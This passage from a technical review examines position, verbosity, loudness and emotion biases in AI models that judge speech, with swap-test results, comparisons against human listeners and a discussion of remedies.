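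Newer models have improved less than the easier test suggests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 17 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash when given both versions of a sentence, but only 6 points higher when given only one. It was also no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at naming the user's emotion.

None of these studies isolates the flat condolence. Miller and colleagues varied the user's voice, but the replies differed in wording, so a judge could choose correctly without hearing how the assistant spoke. A direct test would keep the user's request and the words of the reply the same, record the reply in both a warm and a flat voice, and ask listeners which suits the user. SageLM's test with implied emotions came close, but it used only synthetic replies.

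## Do verdicts survive a change of order or a second run?

A judge that can't tell which of two voices suits the situation usually has to pick one anyway. Its choice may then depend on chance or on something unrelated to quality, such as which clip came first. Developers can check for both by giving the judge the same pair again, once in the same order and once with the order swapped.

### The swap test

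In a swap test, the judge compares clips A and B twice, once with A first and once with B first. The verdict is stable if the judge picks the same clip both times, whereas picking the same position both times means it chose a different clip each time. Six invented pairs show the possible outcomes.

| Pair | Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Stable |
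| 2 | B | B | Stable |
| 3 | Tie | Tie | Stable |
| 4 | A | B | First position both times |
| 5 | B | A | Second position both times |
| 6 | A | Tie | Changed, with no fixed position |

This judge is stable on three of the six pairs. Pairs 4 and 5 cancel out in a simple count of first and second choices, so a judge can appear to favour neither position overall even if many of its verdicts depend on the order.

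When listeners prefer one clip in every pair and the judge can't call a tie, a verdict that follows position is right in exactly one of the two orders. If a share $\ell$ of pairs follow position and the judge is right on a share $c$ of the stable pairs, its accuracy over both orders is

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\ell)\,c + \frac{\ell}{2}.$$

A judge that always picks the first clip therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing.

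Evidence of position bias comes from a judge picking one position more often than the other, or from verdicts that change more often after a swap than after a second run in the same order. A high share of changed verdicts is not enough to prove bias, because a judge that chose at random would also pick the same position in both orders for half the pairs, split evenly between first and second.

### How often the order decides

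Manakul and colleagues ran swap tests with a plain prompt and separate clips. On the spoken Chatbot Arena conversations, where only the content counts, GPT-4o-Audio (December 2024) was stable, giving the same verdict in both orders, on 89.8% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) on 87.4%. Both tended to favour the first reply. The older Gemini 1.5 Flash was stable on only 76.6% and picked whichever reply came first on 18.3%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not reliably favour either position.

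Order mattered much more for pace. GPT-4o-Audio called the second clip faster in both orders for 49.2% of pairs, about twice the 25% expected by chance, which helps explain why its accuracy on pace was no better than guessing. On English naturalness and Mandarin sound quality, it favoured the first clip, so adjusting every verdict in the same direction wouldn't correct the bias. On Thai pronunciation and SpeakBench, it didn't clearly favour either position, but fewer than 80% of its verdicts were stable.

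Clip order affects verdicts most when the two clips are close in quality. Manakul and colleagues grouped the English naturalness pairs by the difference between the two clips' mean opinion scores. As the difference narrowed, GPT-4o-Audio became less accurate and its verdicts depended more on position. Even the closest of these pairs differed by more than one point, so order could have a larger effect on training labels, where the two clips will often be closer.

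*ParaPairAudioBench* measures position bias as the difference between a judge's accuracy when the winning clip comes first and when it comes second. SpeechJudge, the model trained to compare naturalness, had the largest average gap, scoring 29.4 points higher when the winning clip came second. Both accuracies include ties, which contribute little to the gap because they have no winning clip to move. Since ties make up nearly half the pairs, the gap on pairs with a winner was probably closer to 50 points.

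Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model from which Zhang and colleagues built SpeechJudge, had the opposite bias, favouring the first clip on all five qualities, so training seems to have reversed the position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most consistent verdicts of the five models. The human raters judged each pair in only one order, because they might have remembered it the second time, so the benchmark can't show how often people would have changed their minds.

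Du and colleagues compare judges with people, but only on their overall lean toward one position. In their pairwise comparisons of conversations, listeners chose the reply in the top position 49.1% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 52.4% of the time, GPT-4o Realtime 51.5% and Qwen-Omni-Turbo 48.5%. Only Gemini's lean was statistically significant. A judge with a small overall lean could still give many unstable verdicts, as pairs 4 and 5 in the invented example show.

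### Joined and separate clips

*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) ran swap tests on six more recent audio models. The judges compared 40 clean clips with noisy versions, 30 angry clips with neutral ones, and 60 pairs of clips rated for naturalness. In a fourth test, they heard a reference voice in each of 100 sets of recordings and had to pick which of two clips came from the same speaker.

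For most tests, Park and colleagues joined the clips into one recording with a tone between them. They repeated the tests on two of the judges with the clips kept separate. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each judge picked the same position in both orders. Lower is better, and choosing at random would give 50%.

| Judge | Clips | Clean or noisy | Angry or neutral | Naturalness | Same speaker |
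|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Joined | 5 | 17 | 42 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Separate | 20 | 21 | 40 | 100 |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | Joined | 97 | 36 | 76 | 82 |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | Separate | 61 | 37 | 42 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | Joined | 38 | 27 | 55 | 49 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | Joined | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Joined | 100 | 10 | 87 | 100 |
| Voxtral Small | Joined | 60 | 47 | 87 | 80 |

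Qwen3-Omni Thinking always chose the clip in the same position, whatever the clips contained. When both clips were the same recording, it picked the first every time. The choices of Qwen3-Omni Instruct, which has the same base and differs only in its later training, depended much less on position.

The naturalness pairs were fairly easy, since listeners' mean scores differed by at least one point in every pair and by about 1.7 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the six, still picked the same position in both orders for 42% of them. Park and colleagues don't break the results down by score difference, so it's unclear whether the newer models also become less stable as the clips get closer in score.

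A judge's good result on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Audio Flamingo 3 reliably distinguished angry speech from neutral speech, but when comparing clean and noisy clips, it chose by position in every pair. Developers therefore need to run the swap test on the quality they want the judge to rate.

GPT-Audio's verdicts on noise and naturalness depended less on position when the clips were separate than when they were joined, but they were no more accurate. On naturalness, it picked the listeners' favourite 52% of the time with joined clips and 49% with separate ones. By the formula above, with separate clips it was right on about 48% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same after the swap, which is no better than guessing.

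When the speaker clips were supplied separately, both judges' verdicts depended entirely on clip position. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 88% with joined clips to 50%, no better than guessing. Because two unrelated models failed so completely, the cause may be how the prompt labelled the three clips rather than what the models can hear.

These results complicate the advice to join clips. Manakul and colleagues found that joining clips raised GPT-4o-Audio's average accuracy, but they ran their swap tests only on separate clips. A developer who joins clips for a newer model would need to test whether its verdicts are stable in that format.

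### Text judges have the same problem

A cascaded judge compares transcripts rather than audio, but its text model still receives the two transcripts in some order. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 text models as judges on several sets of comparisons, including MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human preferences. The models judged written answers, not transcripts of speech, so the results apply only indirectly to cascaded judges.

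A judge's lean is the distance between 50% and the share of its verdicts that favor one position, with every pair judged in both orders. On MT-Bench, lean ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4.5 for GPT-4o and 8.3 for GPT-5.4.

Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, at 9.4 points, did worse than GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

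Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Chandra and colleagues used for all three judges in their main comparison, had the second-highest lean, at 12.5 points. When every verdict names a winner, a pair with the same winner in both orders adds one choice for each position, so a lean of 12.5 points means that the verdicts followed position in at least 25% of pairs. In Manakul and colleagues' test of spoken content, only 12.6% of the model's verdicts changed at all. The datasets and prompts differ, but these results show no sign that judging from text reduces position bias.

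A poor transcript could make position bias worse. Recognition errors that hide the difference between two replies make them harder for the text model to compare, and Manakul and colleagues found that audio judges rely more on position when comparisons are hard.

### A second run in the same order

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work on text judges in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

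If 30% of verdicts change on a second run, swapping the order will also change about 30%, even when the judge has no position bias. A developer can separate chance from position bias by judging each pair twice with A first and once with B first. If 30% of verdicts change on the repeat and 32% on the swap, most of the instability comes from chance.

Park and colleagues measured how much audio judges varied between runs on a different task, naming the emotion or language of a single clip. At a temperature of 0.7, accuracy under any one condition varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across runs, similar to the 3 points that Chandra and colleagues reported for pairs. Taking the majority of five answers changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

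A judge can be equally accurate on two runs and still give different verdicts. If each run gets 70% of pairs right but they make their mistakes on entirely different pairs, they will disagree on 60% of the pairs. This matters little for a leaderboard, but in preference training it would change which examples the model learns from.

### Repeatable and wrong

A judge that always picked the first clip would give the same verdicts on every run, so consistency across runs doesn't rule out position bias. Two of Norman and colleagues' text judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability (a measure of how well repeated verdicts match) above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, yet both leaned towards one position by more than 10 points.

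Stable errors can have other causes. In one condition of Park and colleagues' labelling task, the judges received a recording and a written description that named the wrong emotion. Five of the six judges were right at most 10% of the time, and repeated runs hardly changed the result.

A verdict can also stay the same when the clips are swapped and still be wrong. With joined clips, Qwen3-Omni Instruct chose the same clip in both orders for 62% of the clean-or-noisy pairs. Its overall accuracy was 26%, which implies that it chose the noisy clip in almost nine out of ten of those stable pairs. It evidently detected a difference but misjudged which clip was better.

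### Are models more consistent than people?

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (July 2026) claims that a model is "structurally more consistent" than human raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three people scored 209 recordings from 1 to 5. Of these, 152 were conversations with a customer-support agent and 57 were clips to which the researchers had added defects.

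The table shows agreement for each quality. The two correlation columns give average Spearman correlations between pairs of raters. The next column gives the percentage of recordings on which Gemini scored within one point of the three people's average. The last column is a baseline, calculated from the published distribution of human scores, and gives the minimum percentage of recordings on which a judge that always answered 4 would be within one point of that average.

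| Quality | Two people | Gemini and one person | Gemini within 1 point (%) | Always "4" (%, at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of accents | 0.08 | 0.04 | 92.3 | 97.1 |
| Clarity of speech | 0.01 | 0.08 | 90.9 | 88.5 |
| Clarity of audio | 0.47 | 0.25 | 89.0 | 87.1 |
| Natural prosody | 0.11 | 0.08 | 67.5 | 59.8 |
| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 0.09 | 0.13 | 66.5 | 91.4 |
| Sound during interruptions | 0.25 | 0.11 | 60.3 | 26.8 |
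| Adapting pace to the caller | 0.17 | 0.10 | 48.8 | 66.5 |
| Overall fidelity | 0.11 | −0.01 | 43.5 | 84.2 |

Gemini's agreement with people looks high mainly where people gave nearly every recording a high score. On four of the eight qualities, always answering 4 would have come within one point of people's scores more often than Gemini did. Gemini was at a further disadvantage on overall fidelity because it could score only 1, 3 or 5, while people used all five values.

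The correlations are also weak evidence that Gemini can replace a human rater. On the five qualities where Gemini came closest to human–human agreement, the correlation between two people was never above 0.17, which means they barely agreed on the order of the recordings and were easy to match. The human correlation for audio clarity was higher, at 0.47, but this came from the added defects. On the natural conversations alone, it was 0.07.

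The study doesn't test the claim about consistency. Gemini scored each recording once, at temperature 1, and the researchers say these settings don't guarantee identical answers. They argue that a model doesn't get tired, have moods or gradually reinterpret the instructions over several weeks. This is a good reason to expect a fixed model to drift less, but randomness could still make its scores vary more between runs than a careful person's would.

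The human variation in the study is also between different people, not between one person's answers on different days. Two raters' average scores differed by 1.12 points on audio clarity, for example, and by 1.68 on sound during interruptions. The equivalent comparison is between two models, which can also differ widely. On the same recordings, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave audio clarity an average score of 4.14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 2.81, though their averages for sound during interruptions were only 0.40 points apart.

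The researchers could test the claim by having the same people and the same model rescore a sample of recordings a few weeks later, then comparing how much each rater's scores changed.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to put the clips in random order. Position bias then can't consistently favour one system, which is often enough for a leaderboard. But verdicts that follow position add no information, so the developer needs more pairs. If 42% of verdicts follow position, as with Gemini 3 Flash on joined naturalness clips, each system's margin shrinks to 58% of its size. Measuring it with the same relative precision takes about $1/0.58^2 \approx 3$ times as many pairs. Random order also doesn't correct the labels on individual pairs.

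Judging every pair in both orders balances the bias within each pair but doubles the cost. At the prices Chandra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o on SpeakBench, judging both orders would cost about $25 with the audio-native judge and $5.50 with the transcript judge. The developer then has to decide what to do with verdicts that changed with the order.

A common approach is to count a pair as a tie when the judge's two verdicts disagree. Gemini 3 Flash was 69% accurate overall on the joined naturalness pairs, and the formula implies about 83% accuracy on the pairs where it chose the same clip twice. Setting aside the other pairs removes many errors but leaves only 58% of the pairs, so each usable verdict takes about 3.4 calls to the judge instead of one. The remaining pairs will also tend to be easier, so a model trained on them has less to learn.

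A changed verdict isn't the same as a tie. Listeners had a clear preference, on average, in all those naturalness pairs, so calling any of them a tie would have been wrong. A changed verdict also can't show whether both replies are good or both are bad, as a typed tie does. For training data, leaving these pairs out or sending them to human listeners is safer than labeling them as equal.

Repeated votes reduce random errors but not position bias. SpeechJudge's 29.4-point gap remained even though *ParaPairAudioBench* used the majority of ten runs for each verdict. Voting can also strengthen the bias. If a judge can't tell two clips apart and picks the second 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent runs will pick it about 75% of the time. Even in Zhang and colleagues' own test, using ten votes instead of one raised SpeechJudge's accuracy by only about 2 points.

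Splitting ten runs evenly between the two orders is better than making all ten in one order, because it balances the position bias while averaging out some of the randomness. Ten runs are worthwhile only if a small pilot shows that verdicts often change between runs. If the judge nearly always gives the same verdict when rerun, two runs, one in each order, give almost the same result.

Running the judge more times won't help it detect a fault it consistently misses. In the full-duplex study, researchers clipped eight recordings, cutting off the loudest peaks and distorting the sound. The human raters' average score for audio clarity fell by at least a point on all eight, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score didn't fall that much on any of them. The study recommends a simple signal-processing check that finds clipped recordings and sends them to human reviewers.

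## Do judges reward longer, louder or livelier speech more than listeners do?

A judge has a verbosity bias if it favours longer replies more than listeners do. Choosing the longer of two replies doesn't by itself show bias, because listeners may prefer it too, perhaps for a useful example or a step that the shorter one omits. Even a preference that listeners share can be a fault if it depends on something unrelated to the quality being rated. For example, people may like the louder of two clips, but a developer comparing synthetic voices doesn't want the volume setting to decide the winner.

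### Longer replies that people rated as equal

Manakul and colleagues tested for verbosity bias using pairs of replies from their spoken Chatbot Arena conversations that voters had called ties. They kept the pairs in which one reply's transcript was at least five tokens (a few words) longer than the other's. Every audio-native judge they tested picked the longer reply significantly more often.

Using ties removes most of the differences in quality, but not all. Each tie reflects one voter's judgment, and another voter might have slightly preferred one of the replies. If longer replies are a little better on average, some of that advantage will remain among the ties, and even an unbiased judge would pick the longer reply slightly more often. Asking several more people to judge the same ties would show how much they share the preference for longer replies. The voters also read the replies instead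 of hearing them.

The preference for longer replies didn't distort the ranking of the chatbots, since none benefited from it consistently, but it could if one system usually gave longer replies. Suppose two systems are equally good, a fifth of their pairs are near-ties, and the judge picks the longer reply in 70% of those. If each system gives the longer reply half the time, the bias doesn't affect their win rates. If one gives it 90% of the time, it wins 66% of the near-ties, which raises its overall win rate by about 3 percentage points. That could decide a comparison between an assistant and a more talkative new version.

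### How often do listeners choose the longer reply?

Du and colleagues measured the same preference in listeners and audio-native judges on MTalk-Bench, their set of spoken conversations. Nobody could call a tie.

| Rater | Chose the longer reply (%) | 95% interval | Reported duration difference (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 56.5 | 53.6–59.3 | +4.7 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1 | 55.2–59.0 | +4.8 |
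| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0 | 50.1–53.9 | +2.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6 | 56.7–60.6 | +6.0 |

Du and colleagues give formulas for the percentages but don't define the duration difference. It is probably the average duration of the chosen replies minus that of the rejected ones, which wouldn't show how much longer a reply must be to win.

The paper concludes that the judges favour long replies more than people do, but its figures don't support this for all three. Gemini favoured them less than listeners did, and only this difference is clearly larger than chance. GPT-4o's rate was almost the same as the listeners' rate, and Qwen's was 2 points above the listeners'.

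A judge that chooses the longer reply as often as listeners do may still be biased towards length, because random errors pull its rate towards 50%. Suppose a judge has no length preference of its own and agrees with a listener on 65% of pairs, whichever reply the listener chose. It would then choose the longer reply in 0.565 × 0.65 + 0.435 × 0.35 = 52% of pairs, which is Gemini's rate. If GPT-4o were no more accurate than that, about 5 points of its 57.1% would come from its own preference for length. However, the listeners and judges may not have compared the same pairs, because Du and colleagues matched systems by their current ratings.

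Some preference for longer replies is reasonable. Du and colleagues found that very short answers did badly, probably because they left out needed reasoning or evidence. They also found that length beyond a minimum often added only repetition.

### Changing one property at a time

Real replies of different lengths also differ in many other ways. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a separate paper from *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made controlled pairs of clips to isolate individual properties. They tested six audio-native judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, UniSRM, SQ-LLM, SpeechJudge and its Bradley–Terry version. All except the Bradley–Terry version could make pairwise comparisons.

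For loudness, they synthesised 80 sentences and changed only the volume. An increase of 6 decibels doubles the height of the sound wave.

The test for richness of content paired 149 sentences from Wikipedia with simpler versions written by people, with both versions synthesised in the same voice. One pair sets "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide" against a 16-word sentence with the same meaning.

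To test liveliness, they used recordings of ten people reading the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, all adjusted to the same loudness. They compared each emotional clip with the same speaker's neutral clip of that sentence.

The judges compared each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias. Fifteen listeners also compared a sample of 60 pairs for overall naturalness and speech quality. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each rater preferred the changed clip, counting each tie as half a preference.

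| Rater | Louder by 6 dB | Richer wording | Happy over neutral | Sad over neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 61.2 | 54.7 | 40.7 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6 | 70.1 | 55.8 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.6 | 66.4 | 47.0 | 36.6 |
| SQ-LLM | 59.1 | 75.5 | 55.1 | 32.8 |
| UniSRM | 57.5 | 84.6 | 59.8 | 55.5 |
| SpeechJudge | 54.1 | 57.0 | 47.8 | 39.2 |
| Average of the judges | 57.8 | 70.7 | 53.1 | 40.3 |

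### Loudness is a shared preference

All five judges significantly preferred the louder clip, but on average slightly less than listeners did. That small gap could arise if the judges shared the listeners' preference but made random errors. Huo and colleagues still call the preference a shortcut, because turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. A text-to-speech system could win more comparisons just by producing louder files.

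The effect was smaller for smaller changes. At 3 decibels, only Gemini 3.1 Pro significantly favoured the louder clip, at a rate of 52.8%. The original clips were also rather quiet, 7 decibels below the level Huo and colleagues used for the emotional recordings, so judges and listeners may have preferred the louder versions because their volume was more comfortable. The preference might disappear or reverse for clips that are already loud.

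### Richer wording and sheer duration

Four of the judges favored richer wording much more than listeners did. Listeners preferred it 54.7% of the time, with a confidence interval of 46.4 to 62.7%, so they may have had no preference. The four judges' rates were above that interval. SpeechJudge's was within it, so there is little evidence that it favors rich wording more than people do.

The listeners heard only 18 of the 149 pairs, while the judges' percentages cover all of them. Reporting the judges' results on the same 18 would make the comparison fairer, but the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain a gap as large as UniSRM's.

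Huo and colleagues tested whether duration alone could produce the preference for the richer clip by lengthening the concise clip with silence or repeated speech. Averaged over the judges, the version with added silence won 41% of comparisons with the original and the version with repeated speech won 46%, so extra length didn't help. The richer clip still won 70% of comparisons when the concise clip was padded with silence to the same length.

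These averages depend heavily on UniSRM, which preferred the clip padded with silence only 8.2% of the time. The other four judges averaged 49%, which is almost no preference. Matching the clips' durations reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the richer clip from 66.4% to 54.4%, so duration may have partly influenced its verdicts.

The judges were supposed to rate how the speech sounded. Listeners gave little weight to the more varied rhythm and melody they heard in longer sentences, although that variety could make a synthetic voice sound more natural.

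### Happy and sad voices

Listeners leaned towards the neutral clip, choosing the happy one 40.7% of the time, while UniSRM, Gemini 3.1 Pro and SQ-LLM significantly favoured the happy one. Random errors could move a judge's rate from 40.7% towards 50%, but not past it, so these three judges seem to reward cheerful delivery in a way that listeners don't.

Most judges agreed with listeners that sad speech was worse than neutral speech, although they penalised it less. UniSRM was the exception and slightly favoured the sad clips. Huo and colleagues treat the preference for neutral over sad speech as largely shared. Listeners didn't rate angry speech. SpeechJudge and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly favoured neutral speech over angry speech, and the other three judges had no clear preference.

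The sentences had no surrounding conversation, so a neutral reading may have been the most natural choice. People might prefer a happy voice when an assistant is congratulating them. The result shows that three of these judges can wrongly rate cheerful speech as better when nothing calls for it. It doesn't mean that developers should make judges ignore liveliness, since some requests call for a lively voice.

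### Separate scores hide the preferences

Most of these preferences were weaker or absent when the judges scored each clip separately. SQ-LLM preferred the clip that was 6 decibels louder in 59.1% of direct comparisons, but gave both clips the same score because its whole-number scale was too coarse to register the difference. Neither Gemini model scored louder clips significantly higher, and the Bradley–Terry version of SpeechJudge gave lower scores to quieter clips but not higher scores to louder ones.

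However, switching to separate scores isn't a reliable remedy. A coarse scale can hide real differences in quality as easily as it hides a bias. Judges also showed biases when they gave separate scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clips with added silence about half a point higher on its ten-point scale, although it had no preference when it compared them directly with the originals. For emotional speech, the emotion significantly affected four of the five judges that gave separate scores.

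### The explanations rarely name the cue

A judge's explanations may not reveal such biases. Huo and colleagues searched the explanations for words that named the property they had changed. In the loudness test, none of UniSRM's explanations contained words such as "loud" or "volume", and 0.94% contained terms such as "amplitude" or "level". All of them contained general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody".

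The extra volume probably changed only a minority of UniSRM's verdicts, but its explanations hardly ever mentioned loudness. When one clip was 6 decibels louder, UniSRM chose it 15 percentage points more often than the quieter one, so roughly one in seven explanations should have mentioned loudness if they were complete.

The judges mentioned repetition more often, in 5.7% of explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27.9% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rarely identified a clip's emotion. In one case, SpeechJudge scored a neutral reading of a sentence 9 out of 10 and a sad reading of it 2. It described the sad voice as flat, slow and full of pauses, and treated these ordinary signs of sadness as signs of a robotic voice.

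Huo and colleagues argue that a developer can't tell from the judges' explanations what affected the verdict. They don't claim that the judges failed to register the cues internally, because a word search can miss a cue described in other terms, and "prosody" can cover several of the changes.

### What a transcript leaves in

A transcript removes loudness, tone and silences but keeps the number of words, so a cascaded judge can still favour longer replies. A text model given a cue-annotated transcript, such as TRACE's, could also favour the louder or happier reply using only the numbers in the transcript.

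Two 2026 studies of text judges seem to conflict on how much length matters. Norman and colleagues report almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges*, by Sadman Kabir Soumik (a different paper from the 2024 one with the same title), finds large differences between five judges, all of which also appear in Norman and colleagues' study.

| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation of length and verdict | *Judging the Judges*: preference for padded replies | The same, with a longer prompt and both orders |
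|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.14 |

Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length within ordinary MT-Bench pairs and each judge's verdict. The largest correlation for any judge was 0.0103. However, large differences in correctness or helpfulness between the answers could have hidden a preference for length that appears only when the answers are close in quality.

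A correlation of zero also doesn't prove that a judge treats length as people do. If people tended to prefer the longer answers in this dataset, an accurate judge should show a positive correlation, and a judge with zero correlation would undervalue length.

The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.02, so some of the 21 values should have been further from zero by chance, although the judges' shared data makes their errors similar. This may be because the two presentation orders cancelled each other out in the calculation. Norman and colleagues warn that their result, from one prompt and one measure, doesn't mean that verbosity bias is solved.

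*Judging the Judges* used pairs of answers meant to be equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and a longer version of each, averaging 178 words, that elaborated without adding new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama scored +0.44, which would mean it chose the longer answer 72% of the time if there were no ties.

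This test is better at detecting a preference for padded answers, but with 50 pairs its margin of error is up to 0.27. Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences are clear, while Claude's apparent preference for short answers could be chance. The paper's summary claim that all the models prefer concise answers contradicts its figures. People did not compare the padded answers, so readers might share some of the judges' preference.

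The judges could detect when extra length was useful. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Both studies used written answers, so neither measures verbosity bias on transcripts of speech. Manakul and colleagues had Whisper transcripts of their spoken conversations, but ran their verbosity test on the audio. Repeating the test on those transcripts would compare transcript-based and audio-native judges on the same ties.

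Length affects listeners differently than readers. At 150 words a minute, a 64-word answer takes about 26 seconds to hear and a 178-word answer about 71. A cascaded judge reads a transcript instead of hearing the extra 45 seconds, so it could match readers' preference for detail and still overrate long spoken answers.

In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five models strongly preferred answers formatted with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. This bias was larger than verbosity bias there. Transcripts remove it because ordinary speech has no such formatting, but it can return if a benchmark gives the judge the assistant's original text.

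### Which remedies work?

Developers can largely remove differences in overall loudness by adjusting both clips to the same level before judging. Huo and colleagues recommend this, along with trimming silence from the start and end. Both steps take little effort, but they are wrong when volume or a pause is part of the task. If a user asks the assistant to whisper, raising the whisper to the level of normal speech removes some of the evidence that the assistant followed the request.

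Telling the judge to ignore length does little. Huo and colleagues added a line to Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt warning against position bias and against letting length influence the evaluation. Its preference for the richer clip fell only from 70.1% to 69.5%. In *Judging the Judges*, asking for scores on several criteria and step-by-step reasoning, and judging each pair in both orders, raised the preference for padding in four of the five models.

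Developers can also correct for length statistically after the judge has given its verdicts. *Judging the Judges* cites an earlier method that does this for win rates. In a simple version, the developer fits

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{judge picks A})}{P(\text{judge picks B})} = s_A - s_B + \beta(\ell_A - \ell_B),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two systems, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their replies, and $\beta$ is the effect of length. Ranking the systems by $s$ estimates how they would compare if their replies were equally long.

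This can correct too much, because it also removes any preference for length that listeners share. Fitting the same equation to human verdicts would give the developer a reference $\beta$. The method also struggles when one system's replies are nearly always longer, because the developer then can't separate the system's strength from the effect of length. It corrects the ranking but leaves the individual labels unchanged. For preference training, pairing replies of similar length is safer, though this leaves fewer pairs and gives the model less chance to learn when a longer answer is useful.

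To measure this bias directly, a developer can have several listeners compare a sample of pairs and keep those on which their votes are evenly split or mostly ties. If the judge picks the longer, louder or happier clip far more than half the time when it chooses a winner in these pairs, it gives that cue too much weight. Detecting a 60–40 preference reliably takes about 200 such pairs. If ties make up a fifth of the data, as in the Chatbot Arena conversations, listeners would have to compare about 1,000 pairs to yield that many.

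Listeners had a clear favourite in the other 800 pairs. If a judge's verbosity bias also changes its verdicts on these pairs, its error rate will be higher when listeners preferred the shorter reply than when they preferred the longer one.
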